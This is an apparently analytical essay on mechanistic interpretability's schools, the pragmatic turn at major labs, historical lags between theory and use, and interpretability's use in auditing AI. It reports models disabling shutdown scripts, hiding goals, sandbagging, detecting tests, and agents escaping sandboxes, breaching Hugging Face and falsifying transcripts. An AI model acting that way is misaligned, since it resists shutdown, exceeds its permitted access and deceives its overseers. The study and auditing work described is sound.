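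The newer community grew out of Chris Olah's work on image classifiers and drew many of its members from AI safety. It published largely on websites and discussed its results on forums. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability", one of which is cultural. In that sense, a paper counts as mechanistic because someone from the newer community wrote it, whatever its method.

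Because the two groups read little of each other's work, they duplicated some of it. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues copied activations from one sentence into the processing of another to find the parts of a language model responsible for gender bias. They called this causal mediation analysis. The newer community called the same kind of experiment activation patching and made it one of its main tools. The two groups were hardly rival schools in Kuhn's sense, since they often used the same methods and accepted the same kinds of evidence.

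This split appears to be closing. Barez and colleagues write that scattered communities have increasingly come together under the newer name. Their own survey is an example, since its authors, including Naomi Saphra, come from both sides. It covers both literatures, using one colour for formally published work and another for work without peer review. A citation study could show how often other researchers read work from the other side, which this survey can't.

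### Six orientations

Today's divisions have more to do with researchers' goals. Barez and colleagues sort current work into six orientations by goals, assumptions and trade-offs. The methods and tests below are typical of each orientation.

| Orientation | Goal | Typical method | Typical test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Safety interventions that work on measurable tasks | The simplest tool available, such as a probe or a prompt | Does it beat simpler baselines? |
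| Ambitious | Complete understanding of a network's mechanisms | Circuits and decompositions | Does the explanation reproduce the network's computation? |
| Developmental | An account of how models learn | Tracking internal structure during training | Does a measurement anticipate a change in ability? |
| Across time | The causes of a model's behaviour | Tracing behaviour to training examples | Does removing those examples change the behaviour? |
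| Introspective | Models that interpret themselves | Training a model to describe its own activations | Do its reports match independent evidence? |
| Automated | Discovery on a larger scale | AI agents that propose and test explanations | Do their explanations hold on new inputs? |

These six schools are largely compatible. Automation is a method any of the others can adopt. Goodfire used AI agents to describe neurons, and Google DeepMind's pragmatists also want to teach agents to do interpretability. Developmental researchers ask a different question from people who study finished models, so both can be right. Introspective work is more contentious because a deceptive model might misreport its own thoughts, but self-reports can still be one source of evidence among several.

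The real rivalry is between pragmatic and ambitious researchers, because they disagree about what counts as success. An ambitious researcher might value a faithful circuit for an unimportant task as a step toward complete understanding. A pragmatist would first ask what the circuit lets people do that a simpler method doesn't.

The ambitious school is still large. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full-time. The school's members disagree about method. Cammarata wants to study a network's neurons and circuits directly, while others first decompose the network into something else.

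### Parameter decomposition

Sharkey's candidate for a new foundation is parameter decomposition. An SAE breaks up a network's activations. Parameter decomposition breaks up its parameters, the numbers that training sets, into components that add up to the original network:

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ

Here θ is the full list of parameters, and each component θᵢ is a list of the same length. Ideally, each component is a mechanism, a part of the network with its own role. For example, if one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, deleting it should not change the network's output on inputs that don't use that fact.

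For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs has two rows of weights. To get each output, the layer multiplies each weight in one row by the matching input and adds the results.

| Part of the layer | Rows of weights | Output for input (1, 1) | Output for input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | (3, 1) and (−1, 3) | (4, 2) | (2, −4) |
| Component A | (2, 2) and (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (0, 0) |
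| Component B | (1, −1) and (−2, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, −4) |

All four of the layer's weights affect both outputs in the table, so they are hard to interpret one at a time. But component A alone produces the output for the first input, and component B alone produces the output for the second.

Infinitely many other sets of components add up to the same layer, so Sharkey gives three requirements for choosing among them. The components must be faithful, meaning that they add up to the original parameters. They should be minimal, so that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input. Each should also be simple, using as little computational machinery as possible. Splitting the layer into its four weights would be faithful and simple, but both inputs would need all four components. Leaving the layer whole would require only one component, but a more complex one. To balance these requirements,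 researchers look for the components that give the shortest description of how the network works on its training data.

In theory, parameter decomposition avoids several problems with SAEs. Designers can always add more entries to an SAE, and doing so split one feature for San Francisco into eleven. Parameter components have to add up to the model's fixed weights, which limits how finely they can divide. They also can't leave a mechanism out, although they may lump it together with others. A single component can include weights from several layers, so researchers don't need a separate tool for computations that span layers. The approach also defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

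These advantages were unproven when Sharkey described them in June 2025, because the methods could not yet handle large networks reliably. Shai doubted that the idea was a new foundation. He rewrote Sharkey's central passage with "activation" in place of "parameter" and argued that it made about as much sense. Sharkey answered that he had not claimed a new paradigm and that a method designed to repair the second wave would naturally resemble it. Shai's rewrite shows that Sharkey's definition of a feature is not enough to distinguish the approach. The requirement that the parts add up to the original weights is a more substantial difference, because activations have no equivalent fixed total.

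If neurons are already readable mechanisms, as Cammarata believes, the return to studying them leaves parameter decomposition with less to untangle. But both approaches study the network's own machinery rather than a list of features extracted from its activations, and both have advocates at Goodfire. They might merge more easily with each other than with the SAE programme.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change course

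Kuhn thought a crisis can end in three ways. Researchers may solve the problem within the existing paradigm, adopt a new paradigm, or set the problem aside for a later generation with better tools. The first major laboratory to change course did something close to setting the problem aside.

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that complete reverse-engineering was no longer its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's disappointment with progress towards that goal. SAEs still reconstructed activations imperfectly, with no sign that the error would disappear. Networks often compensated when researchers switched parts off, which made experimental results harder to interpret. Meanwhile, newer models had begun to behave in ways worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being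 tested.

The team now starts most projects by choosing a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and a proxy task that measures progress towards it on today's models. If the North Star is to find hidden goals in future systems, the proxy task might be to find a goal planted in a current model. A proxy can mislead. A lie detector that only recognises explicit thoughts about lying would score well on a test full of them but miss a careful deceiver. The team therefore advises researchers to keep checking whether a task still measures progress towards the goal.

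Researchers should then try the simplest methods first. The team did this when Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like a drive for self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or comply. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations. The fix may not generalise, since Palisade, another organisation, found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

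The new approach also changed which problems the team considers worth studying. It no longer regards toy networks or GPT-2 small as good default settings, because they are too different from frontier models. Projects on them can still be worthwhile, but they need a stronger justification. The clock algorithm was found in toy networks and the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, so the team is steering newcomers away from the settings that produced the field's best candidates for exemplars and towards a different standard.

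The team's name for its work is also in doubt. Its members say that much of what they propose is not mechanistic interpretability, and that they don't mind. They now include any work that either uses a model's internals or tries to explain its behaviour. Counting researchers by job title would miss this change.

Anthropic's team reported a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had turned towards research it expected to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is concentrating on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, along with basic research on how models think and generalise.

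Lindsey's main reasons concern what safety work now needs. Developers have relied on reading models' written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported a decline in how well people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents, including cases where its models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, which is a natural question for interpretability.

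The two laboratories still differ in how they work. Google DeepMind's team recommends limiting open-ended exploration, often to two weeks, and then finding a task that can validate any insight. It acknowledges that Lindsey's group at Anthropic succeeded by worrying less about tasks at the start. One project Lindsey supervised began with a vague question about what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They then arrived at a practical question, whether strengthening that direction could make the model harder to jailbreak. Nanda, Engels and colleagues think that choosing a task at the outset might have produced nothing useful.

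### The case for full understanding

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal defence of the older goal. Gao argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. The essay compares this to debugging software, where a programmer can either print a few values and guess what went wrong or use a debugger to watch the program run. When two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might if a model is scheming, someone who sees only the behaviour can't tell which is right.

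Gao also argues that advanced AI systems may be very different from today's models, and that a technique is more likely to keep working on them if its users know why it works. Those users may at least get some warning before it fails, which they don't get with a steering vector that suppresses bad behaviour today.

Gao cites increasingly simple and faithful circuits as evidence that full understanding remains possible. These include circuits from OpenAI's work on networks trained with most of their weights set to zero, which leaves few connections to trace. But Google DeepMind's team saw no sign that methods for building interpretable models would become cheap enough for frontier systems. Unless that changes, researchers can use this work to learn how an interpretable network works, but not whether a commercial chatbot is deceiving its users.

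Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a broader criticism of pragmatism in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that curiosity leads to the most important discoveries, and that their value is nearly impossible to foresee. Newton could hardly have predicted what mechanics would make possible before he invented it, let alone chosen the problem because it would be useful within ten years. Ngo also worried that pragmatic research would drift from making models safer towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

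Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risk even if none solves alignment. Ngo did not rule that out, but considered it a matter of luck and preferred more principled work.

Newton's example is weak evidence here because we have forgotten most of the curious people whose questions led nowhere. Ngo's argument still suggests that somebody should keep doing open-ended research. Google DeepMind's team agrees, but says its members disagree about how much. The team mainly objects to the current balance, because it thinks researchers' enjoyment of basic science leads them to choose it more often than its value justifies.

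The disagreement is therefore only partly about numbers. The pragmatists also want to judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, while Gao considers faithful explanation a worthwhile measure of progress. If a general theory of networks took ten years to beat any baseline, it would fail the pragmatists' test for most of that time. But work can pass the ambitious test for years by improving a measure that turns out to be unimportant. The DeepMind team says this happened to its own SAE research in 2024, when the team reduced reconstruction error without learning whether SAEs were useful.

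### Evidence or urgency?

Two of the most influential teams now prioritize near-term safety problems. Goodfire, which produced the main evidence for returning to neurons, has also built probes to catch models cheating on their tasks, as *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes. This looks like convergence, but it has two possible causes with different implications.

If evidence caused the change, researchers have learned that full reverse-engineering is slower or less useful than they hoped. Google DeepMind's team gives this kind of explanation, citing its own disappointing results with SAEs. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda's talk on the change, also begins with case studies that influenced him. The team argues that regular practical tests would be worthwhile even if human-level AI were 20 years away. A change made for these reasons should last when the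 pressure eases and spread to university researchers, who have less reason to hurry.

If urgency is the cause, the teams have changed their priorities because they have less time, and their views about what is possible may hardly have changed. Lindsey's main reasons are closer to this explanation, because they concern why Anthropic needs help from interpretability now and would apply even if full understanding were steadily getting closer. Google DeepMind's team has a similar motive, since it particularly values work that could prove useful within two to five years. Changing priorities out of urgency doesn't settle the scientific dispute, and teams could return to the older programme if someone found a faster way to pursue it.

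The record suggests that both evidence and urgency drove the two decisions, with more evidence behind Google DeepMind's and more urgency behind Anthropic's. The decisions should not be counted as independent. Google DeepMind's main example of good pragmatic work was a project by Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which used steering to stop a model from recognising safety tests. Lindsey also commented on a draft of Google DeepMind's announcement. Both teams work at companies that train frontier models, so they see the same kinds of misbehaviour at about the same time. These shared influences may lead them to the same conclusion even if it is wrong.

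Corporate interests may also have an influence, since companies tend to favour research that helps their own products. Google DeepMind's researchers deny that they were trying to prove themselves useful to Google, and point out that people outside AI companies, such as Buck Shlegeris and Stephen Casper, had argued for a similar approach earlier. That makes a purely commercial explanation less likely. But in December 2025 the team believed that most of the field still preferred curiosity-driven work, so the evidence had not yet persuaded everyone.

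Even if the whole field adopted the pragmatic approach, it might not consolidate in Kuhn's sense. Unlike the parties to the phage treaty, pragmatic researchers agree only on a general rule that methods should be tested on tasks that matter. They choose a new task for each project and use whatever methods work. One team may learn how to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, and another how to find a goal planted in a model, without either team being able to use the other's result. Unless researchers reuse the same tasks and models, the field could become more useful while its results became harder to combine.

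The change could also reduce the supply of new tools. Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that ambitious research produced useful tools, though it fell short of its main goal. A laboratory that needs an answer within 18 months can use those tools but may have little time to develop new ones. That risk is smaller if researchers elsewhere continue the ambitious work, and much larger if they follow the two companies for the jobs and the most interesting models.

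## Did earlier sciences become useful before or after they consolidated?

Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now want results within a few years, so they are counting on their field to become useful before its researchers agree on the foundations. Inventors and doctors have often done useful work before agreeing on the theory behind it, but in other fields nobody could have made anything useful until the theory existed.

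The economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that help explain the difference. Prescriptive knowledge is instructions for making something work, and propositional knowledge describes why it works (Nobel Prize, *From stagnation to sustained growth*, 2025). Before the Industrial Revolution, inventors relied mostly on prescriptive knowledge.

### Use before theory

Thomas Newcomen had no theory of heat when he built a steam engine in 1712 that pumped water out of an English mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and outside air pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Scientists had demonstrated air pressure in the previous century, but historians dispute how much inventors owed to scientists. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Joel Mokyr’s economy of ideas*, most historians of science credit tinkering, while Mokyr gives science a larger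 part.

Engineers did have reliable tables, such as one Henry Beighton published in 1718 that gave the cylinder size an engine needed to raise a given amount of water to a given height. Mokyr (2007), in *The European Enlightenment, the Industrial Revolution, and Modern Economic growth*, counts such tables as useful knowledge because engineers could rely on a regularity without understanding it. A trade can therefore consolidate around shared practice long before it has a theory.

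By 1824 steam engines were draining mines, forging iron and weaving cloth, but some were only about 3 per cent efficient, according to APS's *June 12, 1824* (2009). That year the French engineer Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines, which wrongly assumed that an engine conserves heat. *W. J. M. Rankine and the Rise of Thermodynamics* describes how Rudolf Clausius replaced that assumption in 1850 with what is now the second law of thermodynamics. The theory sets a limit on any heat engine:

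maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side) / (temperature of the hot side)

Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. With steam at 150 °C (423 kelvin) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 kelvin), the limit is 26 per cent. An engineer with a 3 per cent engine therefore knows that it can be much improved, but that no design can exceed 26 per cent at those temperatures. Mokyr sees this kind of guidance as the main advantage of theory. People can invent without theory, but it helps them find faults, adapt a device to new uses and avoid experiments that cannot succeed.

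The steam engine also largely drove the creation of thermodynamics, according to the University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat*. In this case usefulness contributed to consolidation, and a forecaster who looks only for consolidation leading to usefulness would miss that.

Vaccination also came before its explanation. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner took matter from a milkmaid's cowpox sore and put it into a boy's arm. He later exposed the boy to smallpox, and the boy stayed well. Decades later, between the 1860s and the 1880s, scientists established that germs cause disease.

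Ignaz Semmelweis, who also lacked a theory, had less success persuading other doctors. In 1847 he made the staff of a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the share of mothers who died fell from about 11 per cent in 1846 to just over 1 per cent in 1848. Many doctors still rejected his conclusion. Nobel Prize suggests that they might have accepted it sooner if he had been able to show them the bacteria. That is plausible, but vaccination spread across Europe within a few years even though Jenner could not show anyone a virus. Jenner had the advantage of replacing a more dangerous treatment, deliberate infection with smallpox, whereas Semmelweis was telling doctors that they had been killing their patients.

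### Theory before use

In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell published a theory in which electric and magnetic disturbances travel through space as waves. Many physicists remained doubtful until Heinrich Hertz produced and detected such waves in the late 1880s. Guglielmo Marconi was sending telegraph signals with them by 1895.

In 1879 David Hughes, a tinkerer working without the theory, picked up signals from a spark transmitter hundreds of yards away. Leading physicists told him that it was ordinary induction, and he did not publish. Marconi went beyond the theory in 1901, when he reported receiving a signal across the Atlantic. Nobody could then explain why radio waves would follow the curve of the Earth. The following year, two physicists proposed that a layer of the upper atmosphere reflects them.

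Nuclear fission was much harder to put to use by trial and error. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in 1942, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. The bombs needed material that only enormous factories could produce, and no government would have paid for those factories without calculations showing that a bomb was possible.

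Recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, also depended on theory. James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, two Californian laboratories put foreign genes into bacteria in 1973, and US regulators approved human insulin made in bacteria in 1982. But people with diabetes had been injecting insulin from animals since 1922, decades before anyone knew its structure, so the theory was necessary only for the new way of making insulin.

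| Case | Theory | First practical use | Which came first | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | About 1850 | 1712 | Use, by about 138 years | A machine whose output anyone could measure |
| Smallpox vaccination | 1860s to 1880s | 1796 | Use, by at least 60 years | Prevention that a doctor could test on patients |
| Radio | 1865 | Mid-1890s | Theory, by about 30 years | Signalling by an effect that people cannot sense |
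| Nuclear fission | 1938–39 | 1942 (reactor), 1945 (bomb) | Theory, by three to seven years | A weapon too expensive to attempt by trial and error |
| Recombinant insulin | 1953 | 1982 | Theory, by 29 years | A new way to make an existing drug |

In the last three cases, the relevant theory was settled or nearly settled before the practical work began, but it was far from complete. For example, genetic engineers needed to know how DNA codes for proteins, but they could make insulin without knowing how genes build a body.

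### Why assurance is harder

All five uses above involve making something happen, and the maker can see whether it has happened. An engineer who certifies that a boiler will not burst is making a claim about conditions that nobody has yet observed. Experience alone gives weak support for such a claim. Suppose that n independent trials produce no failures. The highest failure rate p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of such a lucky run is given by

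(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 boilers run for a year and none explodes, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly explosion rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million boiler-years without an explosion, under the conditions future boilers will face. Someone who understands how boilers fail can sometimes reach a stronger conclusion from fewer trials.

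This suggests the hypothesis that people can often treat or build something before they have a theory of it, but usually need mature knowledge to be sure it won't fail. Boilers are a good test. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from ignorance* (2022) recounts that engineers were building high-pressure boilers long before they understood how boilers fail.

### Exploding boilers

By 1838 steamboat explosions had killed more than 2,000 Americans, according to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*. The federal government had funded its first technical inquiry by paying the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate the explosions.

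Part of the problem was easy to calculate. The steam pulls at the wall of a cylindrical boiler with a stress of

stress = pressure × radius / wall thickness

In a boiler 1.2 metres across with iron walls 6 millimetres thick, a pressure of 0.7 megapascals, about seven times that of the atmosphere, puts the walls under a stress of 70 megapascals. That is well below the 300 or so that wrought iron can bear. But a seam with a single row of rivets has only about 56 per cent of the plate's strength, which lowers the limit to 168. If corrosion then thins the wall at the seam to 2 millimetres, the stress there rises to 210 and the boiler bursts. The formula was little help to an inspector who did not know how fast the iron would corrode, or how much it would weaken if the water ran low and the plates overheated.

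Even so, boilers became safer while engineers were still learning these things. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* compares explosions and deaths with the amount of steamboat traffic. A federal safety law passed in 1838 had no dramatic effect, but one passed in 1852 sharply reduced explosions at first. However, travel had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning, and the government's research may have helped more than its rules.

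Private inspection came next. The steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi in 1865, killing more than 1,000 people. According to Design World, a Hartford company founded the following year combined boiler insurance with inspections and set high standards for construction. An insurer can manage with fairly modest knowledge because it needs to predict roughly how many boilers will explode, not which ones.

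The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1914, 64 years after Clausius's paper. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* quotes John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer who still objected and accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. Thermodynamics could explain how much work an engine might do but not when a corroded plate would tear, so its consolidation did not solve the problem of boiler safety.

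The code also compensated for missing knowledge with a wide safety margin, limiting the calculated stress to about 20% of the metal's strength. Later editions raised the limit to 25% as materials and inspection improved, and since 1999 it has been about 29%.

The history of boilers therefore supports only a weaker version of the hypothesis. Engineers made boilers much safer through experience, inspection and overbuilding, without a full theory of why they failed, but doing so took most of a century and thousands of people died. Engineers could learn this way because each explosion did limited damage and left wreckage to examine.

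### Counterexamples

Roman engineers built stone arch bridges that still stand, although they had no modern theory of structures. They used far more stone than necessary and changed their designs slowly, so each new bridge was much like ones that had already lasted. Their record also looks better than it was because most of the bridges that fell have been forgotten.

Mature knowledge can also fail to assure safety, and may even lead people to remove a useful safety margin. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had a better theory of suspension bridges than their predecessors. It showed that a slim, flexible deck could carry the traffic and withstand a steady wind. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a moderate wind twisted the deck until it broke. The theory did not cover how a moving deck interacts with the wind.

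Nuclear engineers had a similar surprise but a better outcome. When the first large reactor at Hanford started up in September 1944, it soon shut itself down because fission was producing a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons. The physicists, whose theory had made the reactor possible, had not expected the effect to be so large. Engineers at the chemical company DuPont had insisted on about 500 extra fuel channels as a precaution, and filling them provided enough fuel to overcome the xenon.

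In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) goes further and argues that engineers cannot foresee some failures even in principle. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, which lost part of its cabin roof in 1988, when metal fatigue was already well studied. One accident cannot prove such a general claim, and airliners overall have become extremely safe. But the case is good evidence that a consolidated science can have a serious gap that its practitioners don't know about.

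### How long translation takes

Famous cases may be unusual, so several groups have measured the translation lag across larger samples. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) studied 32 medical interventions, each with at least one article that claimed a benefit and later received 1,000 citations. They measured the time from the first description of each substance or technique to the earliest such article. The median lag was 24 years, and the middle half fell between 14 and 44 years, according to Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*.

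A highly cited claim is not always true, though. The median lag was 44 years for interventions that later studies fully or partly refuted, compared with about 17 for the rest. Many of the refuted interventions were old substances, such as vitamin E, for which researchers had made new, exaggerated claims. According to *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), the citation threshold also left out important successes, including bone marrow transplants and recombinant proteins.

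McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, come closer to testing whether consolidation has to precede use. For each drug, they counted the papers on its target, usually the molecule in the body that it acts on, and fitted a curve to the running total:

log N = log L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N is the number of papers published by year t, L is the eventual total, r sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the midpoint. They call the research "established" at t₀ + 1.32/r, when growth slows most sharply. They reason that papers become less frequent as researchers answer the open questions. This point is therefore a rough measure of consolidation, although researchers may also move on because funding or fashion has changed.

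The curve fitted the research behind 102 of the 138 drugs that US regulators approved between 2010 and 2014. From the start of rapid growth, the research took a median of 25 years to reach the established point, and the drugs took a median of 36 years to win approval. None of the 102 drugs was approved before the established point. Drugs took an average of 8.5 years to win approval if they entered clinical trials after that point, and 11.5 years if they entered earlier. McNamee and colleagues caution that they had no sample of failed drugs and had not shown that immature research causes failure.

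In the same sample, however, the literature did not clearly identify a target for 17 of the 138 drugs. Researchers had found these drugs by their effects on cells or animals, much as Jenner found a vaccine by its effect on people. Maturity was also not enough to make a technology useful right away. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017) reports that the first approval of a targeted or biological cancer drug came an average of 14 years after research on the underlying technology was established.

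Drugs have to pass long trials, but technologies with fewer such hurdles also take decades to spread. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*, examined 13 technologies, from light bulbs to nuclear power. They measured the time from invention until the number in use, or the installed capacity, reached 20 per cent of its peak. The median was 32 years, with a range from 20 years for the LCD television to 69 for the car. The median was 43 years for technologies that generate electricity and 27 for the others, perhaps partly because power stations last for decades and owners seldom replace them early.

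Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) measured the distance between science and invention in citations instead of years. A patent that cites a research paper is one step from science, and a patent that cites only that patent is two steps away. Among 4.8 million US patents, 61 per cent had some link back to a paper. Of the research papers that had been cited at least once, 80 per cent had a link forward to a patent. The links were usually indirect, typically two to four steps long. A link does not prove that the inventor used the research, because lawyers and patent examiners add some of the citations.

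### What the figures leave out

The measured lag between a science's beginnings and its practical use depends on the starting date. Gross and colleagues date solar power from 1954, when Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell. Starting from the 1870s, when physicists observed the underlying effect in selenium, would add about 75 years. McNamee and colleagues' starting dates were on average 12 years earlier than those in a previous study of many of the same drugs. Recombinant insulin took 29 years counting from the discovery of DNA's structure, but 9 counting from the first experiments with foreign genes.

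The end point is just as flexible. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 studies of lags in health research and found few that were comparable. Three arrived at the popular figure of 17 years but measured different parts of the process. Adoption also does not always mean benefit. Morris and colleagues cite the drug lidocaine, which doctors widely gave for 25 years to prevent complications after heart attacks, without evidence that it worked.

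More seriously, most of these samples contain only successes, as histories of science usually do. Gross and colleagues left out failed technologies on purpose, and a list of approvals has no failed drugs. A median lag among successes answers the question "if this works, how long will it take?" A forecaster also needs the chance that it works at all:

P(useful within t years) = P(ever useful) × P(lag of t years or less, if ever useful)

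If one finding in five eventually proves useful, and the median lag for those that do is 24 years, then a finding has a 10 per cent chance of proving useful within 24 years, not 50.

Studies that follow findings forward from publication give a better estimate of how often they become useful. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* followed 101 findings published in leading journals between 1979 and 1983, all of whose authors made strong claims about their medical promise. By 2003, five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those was widely used. Findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years seldom did later. Work with an author from industry reached human trials about eight times as fast, though companies may have joined the projects that already looked best.

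*Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research* covers far more papers. Of 17.1 million medical papers with at least one citation, about 5.6 per cent appeared in a patent and about 0.1 per cent in a guideline or policy document. The recent papers had had little time to be used, so the final shares will be somewhat higher. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that most papers also contribute through later work, so these low rates apply to single results, not whole fields.

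### Was consolidation necessary or sufficient?

Where people could easily try something and see the result, consolidation was neither necessary nor sufficient for a science to become useful. Newcomen built his steam engine and Jenner developed his smallpox vaccine without an agreed theory. Cancer researchers often had mature knowledge for years before they had a drug. Agreement mainly made improvement faster and less wasteful.

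Some effects are too hard to notice, or too expensive to pursue blindly, for trial and error to work. Fission and recombinant DNA required a settled theory in practice, at least of the part of nature the inventors wanted to use. Radio is a less clear case, since Hughes detected radio waves without such a theory. Theory was not enough for any of the three, because they all needed skilled engineers, and the bomb also needed a government willing to employ well over 100,000 people.

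Reducing the average number of accidents required agreement on practice more than on theory. Shared records, inspections and eventually a common code helped make boiler explosions rarer while engineers were still working out the causes. This approach works only if society can tolerate the early failures and each new machine closely resembles the last.

When even one failure is unacceptable, engineers can't learn the failure rate by waiting for accidents, so mature knowledge of how the system fails seems close to necessary for assurance. A wide safety margin can make up for some ignorance, as it did at Hanford, but engineers have to know which quantity needs the margin. Mature knowledge is still not sufficient, since the engineers behind the Tacoma bridge and the Flight 243 aircraft had a good deal of it, and both structures failed.

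## What has interpretability delivered for alignment so far?

Researchers can test a method for finding planted flaws in an AI model by counting how often it works, which makes the task more like building a steam engine than certifying a boiler. If interpretability develops as the earlier sciences did, it should help detect flaws long before it can show that a model is safe. The results from 2025 and 2026 roughly fit that pattern, but in several tests, methods that never looked inside the model did as well as interpretability or better.

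The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests new models. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divided oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Interpretability has a different record in each.

### Auditing models with planted goals

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing experiment. They gave a language model documents describing 52 invented flaws in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training. One such flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the language model to exploit most of the flaws. It exploited the others as well, so it had apparently learned a general goal of getting high scores from the reward model. It also learned not to reveal this goal.

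Four teams tried to identify a model's hidden goal, knowing only that it had one. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only chat with the model and failed. This is good evidence that auditors need more than chat access, but much weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search training data that described the flaws.

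Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in 2026 with AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompted the model, especially ones that used other AI models to write many varied prompts. Some tools, including interpretability tools, produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them alone but did not help the agent solve more cases.

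AuditBench also suggests that the earlier contest was fairly easy. Models that learned their behaviour from documents, as Marks and colleagues' model partly did, were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations.

Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to catch. In December 2025, AISI published an auditing game that tested ten methods of detecting it. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones. The second team could not do so reliably, even with access to the models' internals. Training a model on a single correct demonstration of a task brought back hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

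The most encouraging recent result for interpretability is Shone and Dunlap's finding, in November 2026, that descriptions of individual neurons helped auditors. Trained classifiers were usually better than these neurons at detecting harmful text, but an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model has no labelled examples to train a classifier on. The fair baseline for neuron descriptions is a good set of questions, as in AuditBench.

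### Explaining what went wrong

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, investigated with Redwood Research. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the investigators had six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and the agents' message board.

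The agents had researched ways to edit or delete their transcripts. METR found that they had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better falsifications. Independently examining the model's internals would have been valuable. According to Henry, neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions interpretability, and OpenAI told METR that the main model was not available even to its own researchers.

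Access to the model would have solved only part of the problem. Companies do not store every activation, though investigators can usually recompute them by running the transcript through the same model again. If an agent has edited the transcript, they will get the activations for the edited version. To avoid this, they would have to record the important activations during the original run, which means deciding in advance what to look for.

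Reading text was also a strong baseline in this case. OpenAI normally uses a monitor that reads its models' written reasoning, but the monitor was not running on these agents. The company says it would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

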